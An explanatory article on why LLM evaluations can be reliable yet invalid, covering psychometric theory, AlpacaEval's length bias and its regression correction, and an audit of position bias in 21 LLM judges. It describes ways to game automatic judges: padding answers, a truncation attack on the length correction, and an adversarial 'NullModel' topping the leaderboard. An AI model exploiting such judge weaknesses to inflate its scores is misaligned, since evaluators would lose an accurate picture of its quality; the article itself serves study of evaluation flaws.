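# Reliable but Invalid: How Evaluations of Language Models Can Consistently Measure the Wrong Thing

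## What reliability and validity mean, and how they come apart

An evaluation of a language model scores the model's outputs and uses the scores to support a conclusion, such as "model A is more accurate than model B". The scores can come from experts, ordinary users, a computer program or another language model. Psychologists and educational researchers have studied this kind of procedure for more than a century, and they distinguish two properties of it. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across runs, raters or items. Validity is how well the evidence supports the claim drawn from the scores. The easy ways to check an evaluation, such as running it again or adding a second rater, test its reliability, and an evaluation can pass all of them and still lead to a false conclusion.

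In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer counted as correct was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs. If the models, each about 68% accurate, had made errors independently, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer, and Kohli estimates that 99.99% of their unanimous answers would have been correct. The actual figure was 90.9%, so about 29 of the unanimous answers were wrong.

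The models were making the same mistakes. On the pairs that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were pairs the models labeled as contradictions but the people did not. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and a tenth model of the same sort would add very little. Some of these errors are arguable, since a third of the pairs came from those on which the 100 people disagreed most. But the difficulty of the pairs explains only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy (72%) and what independent voters would have reached (about 94%).

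### Evaluator, criterion and claim

Three parts of an evaluation have to fit together. The evaluator is the person or system that gives the scores. The criterion is the question the evaluator answers. The claim is the conclusion someone draws from the scores.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two models answers patients' questions about medicines more accurately. It shows pharmacists pairs of answers and asks which one contains fewer factual errors. Model A wins most of the comparisons, so the hospital concludes that model A is more accurate on questions of this kind. This design is sensible, but changing any one part of it is enough to spoil it.

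- **A different evaluator.** Patients replace the pharmacists and get the same question. Most of them cannot check a dose or a drug interaction, so they have to go by what they can see, perhaps how confident the answer sounds. They may well agree with one another.
- **A different criterion.** The pharmacists stay, but the hospital asks which answer they prefer. They can still spot errors. Nothing in the question tells them that errors are what counts, though, and a pharmacist might reasonably prefer a clear, kind answer with a small slip in it.
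- **A different claim.** The pharmacists and the question about errors both stay, and the hospital concludes that patients who use model A will take their medicines more safely. The scores are as good as they were. They just carry no information about whether patients understand the answers or act on them.

The third change is the easiest to miss because nothing in the data looks different. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about automatic scorers. A scorer that works for judging whether a source supports a statement may not work for judging whether a model declines to answer when it should, or whether it expresses doubt. The paper therefore applies validity to the combination of the outcome, the two prompts being compared, the population and the sampling plan, not to the scorer alone.

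Even a very simple mismatch between a test and what it is meant to measure can persist when the test is repeated. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. In one documented case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so rerunning the tasks would presumably have produced the same result.

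### Reliability across runs, raters and items

Repeating a measurement can mean several things, and a high figure for one kind of repetition does not imply a high figure for another.

Test-retest reliability means that if the same evaluator scores the same material again and nothing has changed, the scores should be the same. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case where this reliability was missing. A statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching ability rarely changes that fast. The equivalent check for an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares the outputs of language models) is to submit the same answers several times.

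Inter-rater reliability concerns agreement between raters. The raw percentage of agreement can overstate reliability because some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of the answers (81% where both pass, 1% where both fail). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90% of them get a kappa of only 0.44. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic of this kind.

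High agreement among raters also doesn't show that the conversations they rated were realistic. Many evaluations of agents use a language model to play the human user, and Caban cites an experiment in which these simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Caban argues that raters who agree perfectly on how an agent handled such conversations are agreeing about a distorted input.

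The remaining kind, inter-item reliability, is the degree to which the separate items of a test or checklist tend to rank the same answers high and low. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how easily people can misread it. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. KR-20, a standard coefficient of inter-item reliability, was 0.52, which looks poor. But it was also 0.52 for the correct marks, which Zhu knew from having constructed the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at its measured 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. It therefore mostly reflected the pool of answers. Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones showed that the judge was lenient, which KR-20 could not have shown.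 The judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

### Irrelevant differences and missing parts

A construct is the property a score is meant to measure, such as factual accuracy or helpfulness. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes two ways a test can mismeasure its construct and says that both occur to some degree in every assessment.

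Construct-irrelevant variance means systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Messick calls it "excess reliable variance", and it is reliable in the sense that the differences recur when the measurement is repeated. It can lower scores, as when a history test in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves, or raise them, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know. Both problems have close equivalents in language model evaluations. A scoring program that accepts only one format marks correct answers wrong when they are laid out differently, and a model trained on the test questions scores higher because it has memorised them.

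The counterpart is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to cover. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Nearly 93% of the relevant coverage went to two topics, the tendency to state falsehoods and the reliability of performance. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development got none. A model could score well on every question without anyone learning whether it is safe in those three respects.

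What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits that this can be contentious. Skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. The construct also matters for verbosity bias, the best-known contaminant in evaluations of language models, which is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. If users like long answers, this preference may be relevant to a claim that users will like a model's answers, but it contaminates a test of whether the answers are accurate.

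### A score in three parts

A little arithmetic shows how a score can repeat almost perfectly and still say little about quality. Write the score that an evaluator gives to an answer as a sum:

score = quality + stable irrelevant preference + random error

The stable preference, which might be for length or a confident tone, stays the same each time the evaluator sees the same answer, while the random error changes. Variance measures how much each part differs from answer to answer, and when the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the score. Suppose quality contributes 0.4, the stable preference 0.5 and random error 0.1, for a total variance of 1.

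If the evaluator scores the same answers twice, quality and the stable preference stay the same, so the two sets of scores correlate at (0.4 + 0.5) / 1 = 0.90, which most people would call excellent reliability. The correlation between the score and quality is the square root of quality's share of the variance, √0.4, or about 0.63.

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains why scoring every answer ten times and taking the average reduces random error. Suppose students are asked their age, and before each reply they secretly flip a coin, adding a year for heads or subtracting a year for tails. Every reply is wrong, but the average of ten replies from one student will be close to the truth. If every student instead always subtracts two years, the average will be two years too low no matter how many replies are collected.

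Averaging ten runs cuts the error variance from 0.1 to 0.01 and does not change the other two parts, so the total falls to 0.91. The correlation between two ten-run averages is 0.90 / 0.91, about 0.99. The correlation with quality becomes √(0.4 / 0.91), about 0.66. The last two columns of the table show how this affects the choice between two answers, assuming also that all three parts are normally distributed.

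| Scores used | Correlation between repeats | Correlation with quality | Two repeats pick the same winner | The winner is the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.90 | 0.63 | 86% | 72% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.99 | 0.66 | 95% | 73% |
| Average of endlessly many runs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% | 73% |

So ten times the work makes the evaluation look much more trustworthy but improves its choices by about one percentage point. Adding questions would not necessarily help either. If model A habitually writes in the style the evaluator favours and model B does not, more questions give a more precise estimate of a difference that is partly stylistic.

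The example artificially treats quality as a known quantity. In practice nobody observes quality directly, but researchers can sometimes put limits on its share of the reliable variance in scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test of creativity, defined as unrelated to knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some inventiveness, creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. One could do the same with an LLM judge and the length of answers, as long as length and quality are unrelated in the pool. They are often related, because a fuller answer can be better, and separating them takes more elaborate methods.

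### Why reliability is a ceiling

According to classical test theory, the body of statistics behind these calculations, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. This is because random error is unrelated to everything else, so a score can correlate with quality only through its repeatable part. In the example, the repeatable part correlates with the score at √0.90, about 0.95, and with quality at √(0.4 / 0.9), about 0.67. Multiplying the two gives the 0.63 from before.

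The 0.95 is the ceiling. The other factor, 0.67, could have been anything from 0 to 1 with the same reliability. For example, a program that scores answers by counting their words has a reliability of exactly 1, so its ceiling is also 1. But if long and short answers in the pool are equally accurate, its scores have zero correlation with accuracy.

The term "true score" in classical test theory makes reliability easy to confuse with validity. A true score is the average that a person or answer would get over endless repetitions, so it includes the effect of a stable preference for length. Scores can therefore be close to the true scores, and so highly reliable, without measuring what the test is meant to measure.

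Poor reliability, however, does limit validity. A score with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate with quality above 0.5. A reliability check can therefore rule out a strong claim about individual scores, but it cannot establish one. Cronbach and Meehl go further and warn that high consistency between items "may lower validity". They mention a reasoning test in which scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Such a habit produces agreement between items that has nothing to do with reasoning.

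### Two accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what validity is a property of. On the older and more widely held account, it belongs to an interpretation of scores. Cronbach and Meehl were writing about traits like anxiety, for which psychologists had no agreed measure to check a test against. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl conclude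 that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", so a single test can support one inference and fail to support another.

Messick extended this view of validity to cover the actions people take based on scores and the consequences of those actions. Michael Kane later described the argument from score to conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other things are at best indirect evidence of this. In *Measuring the Mind* (2005), his book on the foundations of psychological measurement, Borsboom complains that the theorists' concept of validity has become "strangely divorced" from what working researchers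 mean by the word. The complaint has some merit, since someone who asks whether an LLM judge measures accuracy usually wants to know whether differences in accuracy cause the differences in scores.

In the three-part example, however, the bare causal definition has the awkward result that the score is a valid measure of quality, because better answers get higher scores, and also of length, if the stable preference is for length. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity*, a later statement of the causal view, requires a causal relationship "of sufficient strength". This helps, but it does not specify whether a 40% share of the variance is sufficient.

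The causal account requires that the attribute exist, but "overall quality" may not be a single attribute. Accuracy, completeness and tone can vary separately, and when they do, no single attribute causes the scores. The interpretation account could still support a narrower claim from the same data, for instance that a certain group of users tends to prefer model A. That flexibility suits the evaluation of language models, where people routinely use one set of scores to support several claims. The causal account is more useful for designing experiments, such as changing only the accuracy of an answer to see whether the score changes, then changing only its length. On either account, repeatable scores may still be invalid.

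### From psychology to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach did much to bring this vocabulary into machine learning. They observed that computer scientists tend to test a model by how well it predicts unseen data, and tend to conflate a construct with its operationalization, the concrete procedure used to measure it. Their main interest was fairness, and their clearest example comes from American healthcare. Health systems used software to select the patients with the greatest needs for programmes that offered extra care. The software predicted future costs as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Testing how well the software predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because cost was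 the wrong target.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, from whether the numbers look plausible to what happens when people use them. The most relevant to LLM judges is convergent validity, the degree to which a new measure agrees with established measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security when nobody has properly validated the established measure. For example, tools that predict reoffending from arrest records will tend to agree with one another, but all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

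*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) finds the same weakness in the case for LLM judges, which at first rested mainly on correlations with human ratings. It examines how later papers used SummEval, a standard collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, following a written definition. One paper gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but added a remark about "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A third simply asked which summary was more fluent. The judges' scores may still correlate with the human ratings, even though the judges and the people were answering different questions.

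## AlpacaEval: an automatic judge that rewarded long answers

People also trusted AlpacaEval because its results correlated with human ratings. Researchers at Stanford released the benchmark in May 2023 as a cheap substitute for asking people which of two answers they prefer, and it was widely used through 2024. A run cost less than $10 and took a few minutes. The judge, a version of GPT-4, was more consistent than human raters and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But it tended to pick the longer answer, so a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

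### How the benchmark worked

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, taken from five existing collections of requests to chatbots. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a preference. The win rate is the average preference for the tested model over all 805 instructions, and a baseline always scores 50% against itself. In the first version, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was the baseline and GPT-4 was the judge. Version 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and recorded the judge's preference as a probability, so a near-tie counts as about half a win.

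The maintainers checked the first judge, GPT-4, against crowd workers, four of whom compared each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the workers 69.2% of the time, and a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Both figures are less impressive given that always picking the longer answer scored 62.2%. But GPT-4 was clearly doing more than measuring length, because its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, compared with 0.27 for the length rule's ranking. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.)

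A judge's consistency did not show whether it favored long answers. GPT-4's verdict on a pair differed from the majority of its other verdicts on the same pair 14.6% of the time, while one crowd worker differed from the other workers 34.3% of the time. Of the language models in the maintainers' main comparison of judges, Llama 3 70B was the most consistent, with 8.2% disagreement, but it also had the strongest preference for length. It picked the longer answer 79% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. ChatGPT was the least consistent, with 34.1% disagreement, and had the weakest preference, picking the longer answer 59% of the time. GPT-4 picked the longer answer 68% of the time and the crowd workers 64%.

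### One model, three lengths

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's score depended on the length of its answers. They ran each of six models three times: with no special instruction, with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary, and with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible."

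GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, scored 50% by default because it was compared with itself. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The effect was large enough to reorder models. Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% by default, below the 18.3% of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, but reached 24.4% when told to be detailed.

This experiment changed more than length, because a request for detail can bring out useful content and a request for brevity can suppress it. Some of the 41-point range may therefore reflect real differences in the quality of the answers. Dubois and colleagues also disliked the result because people read a leaderboard as a comparison of models and don't expect one sentence in the prompt to decide the outcome.

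AlpacaEval's creators had known that the judge preferred longer answers. They did not correct for this at first because their human raters had a similar preference, and because they meant the benchmark as a tool for developing Alpaca, one of Stanford's own models. The choice was defensible for that purpose. But once the scores appeared on a public leaderboard, people drew a different conclusion from them, and developers had a reason to exploit the preference.

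### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. Nobody observes this directly, so they estimated it with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They treated each verdict as the result of three influences:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

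The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. It gives 50% when t is zero, more than 50% when t is positive, and less than 50% when t is negative.

- **Model term:** θ_m − θ_b. This is how much the judge favours the tested model m over the baseline b in general.
- **Length term:** φ × tanh(d / s). Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
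- **Instruction term:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x. The number γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much that matters for each model. A baseline that is unusually good at coding, for example, will be harder to beat on coding tasks.

Dividing d by s puts the length differences on a common scale. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, then makes each further increase in length count for less. It is nearly linear near zero and flattens out at 1 and −1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and three give 0.995. This diminishing effect is sensible, since going from one paragraph to three should matter more than going from ten to twelve.

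The function is also symmetric about zero, so if the two models swap places, d changes sign and so does the length term. The model and instruction terms change sign too, so the two win rates still add up to 100%, and a model still scores 50% against itself. Dividing each win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

Fitting starts with a joint regression on all the models, which estimates the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions. A separate regression for each model then keeps those difficulties fixed and estimates the remaining terms from the judge's verdicts on that model's answers. Because these regressions are separate, adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores, and φ comes from comparing a model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones.

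To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets d to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and the average of the remaining predictions is the new score:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of logistic(model term + instruction term)

Suppose a model's term is −0.4, its φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%. The judge would choose this model's answer more often than not, but according to the regression, that is because of its length.

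### Defending the correction against truncated answers

This kind of correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the answers that beat the baseline at about the baseline's length and cut all the others to a few characters. Because only the very short answers would lose, the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues tried this attack on a set of GPT-4 answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of only 3.7%, but the uncorrected formula gave them 25.9%. To reduce the effect, Dubois and colleagues added regularisation, which penalises large values of φ when the regression is fitted. The regression then explains poor results by the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. The score of the truncated answers fell to 12.2%, while the scores of models with unaltered answers hardly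 changed. The penalty weakened the attack but did not eliminate it, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate.

### What the correction achieved

The table shows each model's win rate with no special instruction and the difference, in percentage points, between its highest and lowest win rates across the three prompts.

| Model | Raw win rate | Raw range | Length-controlled win rate | Length-controlled range |
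|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0% | 41.4 | 50.0% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 10.9 | 23.7% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 13.8 | 30.2% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 15.2 | 25.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 5.4 | 19.3% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 0.9 | 5.9% | 2.3 |

The baseline's length-controlled scores ran from 41.9% to 51.6%, so its range narrowed from 41 points to about 10. Mixtral's scores became almost constant. Relative to the size of the scores, the average spread across the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement is less consistent in percentage points. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of the remaining spread may be legitimate, since a model prompted to be brief will sometimes leave out something important.

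The leaderboard changed as well. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. One open model trained on preference data, with answers averaging 2,521 characters, dropped eight. Proprietary models generally gained, and open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback fell the most. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for long answers, though their data can't show whether anyone did so deliberately.

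The main evidence for the correction was that it brought AlpacaEval's leaderboard closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If there were no ties, the typical difference in a model's rank (the root mean square) fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. That improvement would be useful, but it is uncertain, because a bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times, gave a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

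Two simpler corrections did nearly as well on this measure. One averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers, and had a correlation of 0.95. It was very easy to cheat, because truncating answers raised its score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the length difference, and had a correlation of 0.96. Truncation raised its score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but it was more sensitive than the regression to prompts to be brief or detailed.

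### When length is part of quality

The regression treats the effect of a model's answer length on the verdict as unwanted. But if a model's longer answers win because they contain a worked example that its shorter ones lack, the regression attributes those wins to length, since it has no variable for worked examples. Setting the length term to zero then removes the effect of the worked examples too.

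In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated with conditional entropy, a measure from information theory.

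First they had GPT-4 write answers with similar information mass but different desirability, and compared these with its normal answers. Repeating an answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and the repeated answers won less than 50% of the time. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Then they varied the information without changing desirability, and the judge preferred detailed answers to normal ones and normal ones to concise ones. In another test, they asked GPT-4 for answers in fixed length ranges. The raw win rate rose from 20.7% for answers under 200 words to 71.2% for answers of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words.

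The judge preferred answers without obvious padding and seems to have favored those that covered more ground, so it did not simply reward length. Entropy cannot show whether it favored broader answers too much, because a paragraph can contain a lot of information that the user did not need. When one instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, the judge chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

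Hu and colleagues then brought in 25 people who worked in the technology industry and knew language models well. They divided the 805 comparisons into eight parts and gave each part to five people.

| GPT-4's instructions | People's win rate | Judge's raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

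People chose the concise answers even less often than the judge did. In all three rows, the raw win rate is within about 5 points of the human win rate, while the length correction moved the score away from the human rate, by as much as 24 points. Concise answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the comparison is unreliable because length affects what people prefer.

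The length-controlled rate estimates a preference between answers of equal length, whereas Hu and colleagues' raters saw answers of unequal length. That is a fair objection to testing the rate against their judgments, but voters on Chatbot Arena also saw answers of whatever length the models wrote. If agreement with those voters is evidence for the correction, then disagreement with Hu and colleagues' raters must count against it. Perhaps the correction helps to rank different models that write in their usual styles, but does badly at predicting how people will react when one model becomes much briefer.

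Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, controls length before the comparison. It has GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compares each tested answer with a baseline answer in the same range. On these matched pairs, the win rates from people and from the judge differed by only about one point on average. However, a range of 200 words is wide enough for one answer to be several times as long as the other, and a baseline that must fill 800 words may contain padding. AdapAlpaca can still show how much of an improvement remains when lengths are similar. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the largest Tülu 2 model's raw win rate by 8.3 points and its AdapAlpaca win rate by 7.0 points, so most of the gain was probably not due to length.

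*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests don't make clear how long the answer should be, and proposes stating a length limit in the instruction. The paper also found that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

Whether to adjust for length depends on the claim being made. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may want to know which model's answers people will like as written, so the extra content in longer answers should count. A researcher testing a new training method may want to know whether it does anything besides lengthen the answers, so a comparison at equal length makes sense. Neither the raw nor the length-adjusted score supports a claim about accuracy. AlpacaEval prompts the judge for a preference, the maintainers observed that automatic judges gave more weight to style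 than to content such as factual correctness, and longer answers have more room for errors.

### Models that never write short answers

Estimating how a model would do at the baseline's length requires some of its answers to be near that length. Statisticians call this the positivity assumption. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check it. If every answer from a model is much longer than the baseline's, tanh(d / s) is close to 1 for all of them. The length term is then nearly constant, so the regression can barely separate its effect from that of the model term.

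In a possible example from the paper, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose answers became about 1,900 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high given its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that checks responses against known answers. The researchers suspected that the length correction had failed because there were too few short answers, but they did not test this.

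Hu and colleagues' fixed ranges suggest that the error can also go the other way. The length-controlled rate was 54.3% for answers of 600 to 800 words but 36.2% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words, although the raw rate dropped only 4 points. The baseline's answers averaged 364 words, so the regression had to estimate performance at a length far shorter than any of these answers. Worse writing at 800 to 1,000 words may explain some of the 18-point drop, but probably not all of it. As a remedy, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* proposes asking a model that writes such long answers for some shorter ones and including them in the regression.

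### Human votes as the standard

Dubois and colleagues called Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledged that its users might focus on surface features. The crowd workers in AlpacaEval's own check showed a similar tendency, picking the longer answer 64% of the time, though the maintainers suspected that this came partly from the way they had collected the ratings. Hu and colleagues found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 preference datasets that developers use for training. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that length and formatting influence the Arena's votes too, since controlling for them changed the ranking.

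As Jacobs and Wallach noted about convergent validity, two measures can agree because they share a fault. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts raised their agreement with the Arena's voters. If the voters had favoured length exactly as GPT-4 did, the agreement should have fallen. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4's preference for length was stronger than the voters', or of a different kind. The rise in agreement is evidence that the raw win rate had a problem, but much weaker evidence that the corrected rate measures quality, because a score could match the Arena's ranking perfectly and still reproduce whatever preference for length the voters had.

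The 0.98 correlation may also slightly overstate how well the correction works. Dubois and colleagues used correlation with the Arena both to compare several corrections and to report how well the chosen one worked. Also, 38 models of very different strength are fairly easy to rank roughly correctly, which is why the raw win rate had already reached 0.94. Developers more often need to choose between two similar models, and the correlation helps little with that.

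### How the benchmark is regarded now

The AlpacaEval leaderboard was last officially updated on 27 December 2024, so it contains no models from 2025 or 2026. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, described it as "stale" in October 2026. Correcting for length also did not make the judge hard to fool. A constant, uninformative response could still win often, and an adversarial entry called NullModel has the highest length-controlled win rate on the leaderboard, at 86.46%.

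Researchers still use the test. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, includes length-controlled scores from AlpacaEval 2. It uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, a change that cut the cost by about 90% but made the results not comparable with the old leaderboard. The Olmo team calls the benchmark an imperfect signal and dislikes the style of the answers that do well on it, but admits, "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it." A small laboratory needs the attention, and there are few other tests of how well a model chats.

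Research on training methods now often reports the raw and length-controlled win rates side by side. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a variant of direct preference optimisation with the original at 16 combinations of settings. The variant had the higher length-controlled rate in 13 of them and wrote shorter answers in 12, so length is unlikely to explain its advantage. The length correction suits this narrower use better than it suits ranking chatbots in general, because the two models start as the same model and differ mainly in their training.

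Length adjustment has also spread to newer benchmarks. Arena-Hard-v2 turns a judge's head-to-head verdicts into a strength score for each model, and has a built-in option to estimate the effect of relative length at the same time. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports Arena-Hard-v2 results with and without that adjustment, then repeats the evaluation with a different judge.

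## An audit of 21 LLM judges: what repeatable verdicts leave out

The evidence about AlpacaEval mostly concerns two versions of GPT-4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine companies, some released as late as March 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges compared pairs of answers from three collections: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, each labelled with an expert's preference or a tie; 350 pairs from JudgeBench, labelled for objective correctness; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For models that normally reason before answering, Norman and colleagues suppressed most or all of the reasoning, so the results may not hold for those models in ordinary use.

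### Stable verdicts that depend on position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, when the order should not affect its verdict. To measure it, Norman and colleagues showed the judges every MT-Bench pair in both orders. A judge without this bias picks the answer shown first half of the time, so the size of the bias is the difference between 0.5 and the share of times the judge picks that answer. They also had 17 of the judges repeat the same comparisons three to five times, and calculated test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, corrects for chance and works for any number of runs.

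Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest reliability of the 17, at 0.992, and also the largest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. The high reliability isn't surprising, because the judges ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

The two position figures are probably too high, though. If Qwen never calls a tie, a bias of 0.192 means that its verdict changes with the order on at least 38.4% of pairs, because only those pairs can move a position's share of verdicts away from one half. In the reliability runs, Qwen's verdict changed on only 18.9% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's changed on 12.2%, when its figure would require at least 25%. Perhaps ties distorted the position figures, or perhaps they are the full difference between the two positions' shares, which is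 twice the distance from 0.5. Either way, both judges would fall below the 0.10 that Norman and colleagues treat as severe.

The paper's main point still holds. Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompt, but swapping the order of the answers changed almost a fifth of them. On JudgeBench, swapping changed 36.7% of verdicts, even though reliability was 0.979.

The distance from 0.5 can also make a judge look better than it is. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but swapping the order of the answers changed 18.1% of its verdicts, nearly as many as for Qwen. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they largely cancelled out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar rate of 14.7% for the same model on a different set of pairs.

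Some of MiniMax's changes were presumably plain inconsistency, since its test-retest reliability was 0.888. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) separates such inconsistency from the effect of answer order by sending each original prompt twice. It takes the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places and subtracts the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. In its tests, answer order hardly affected the verdicts of five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

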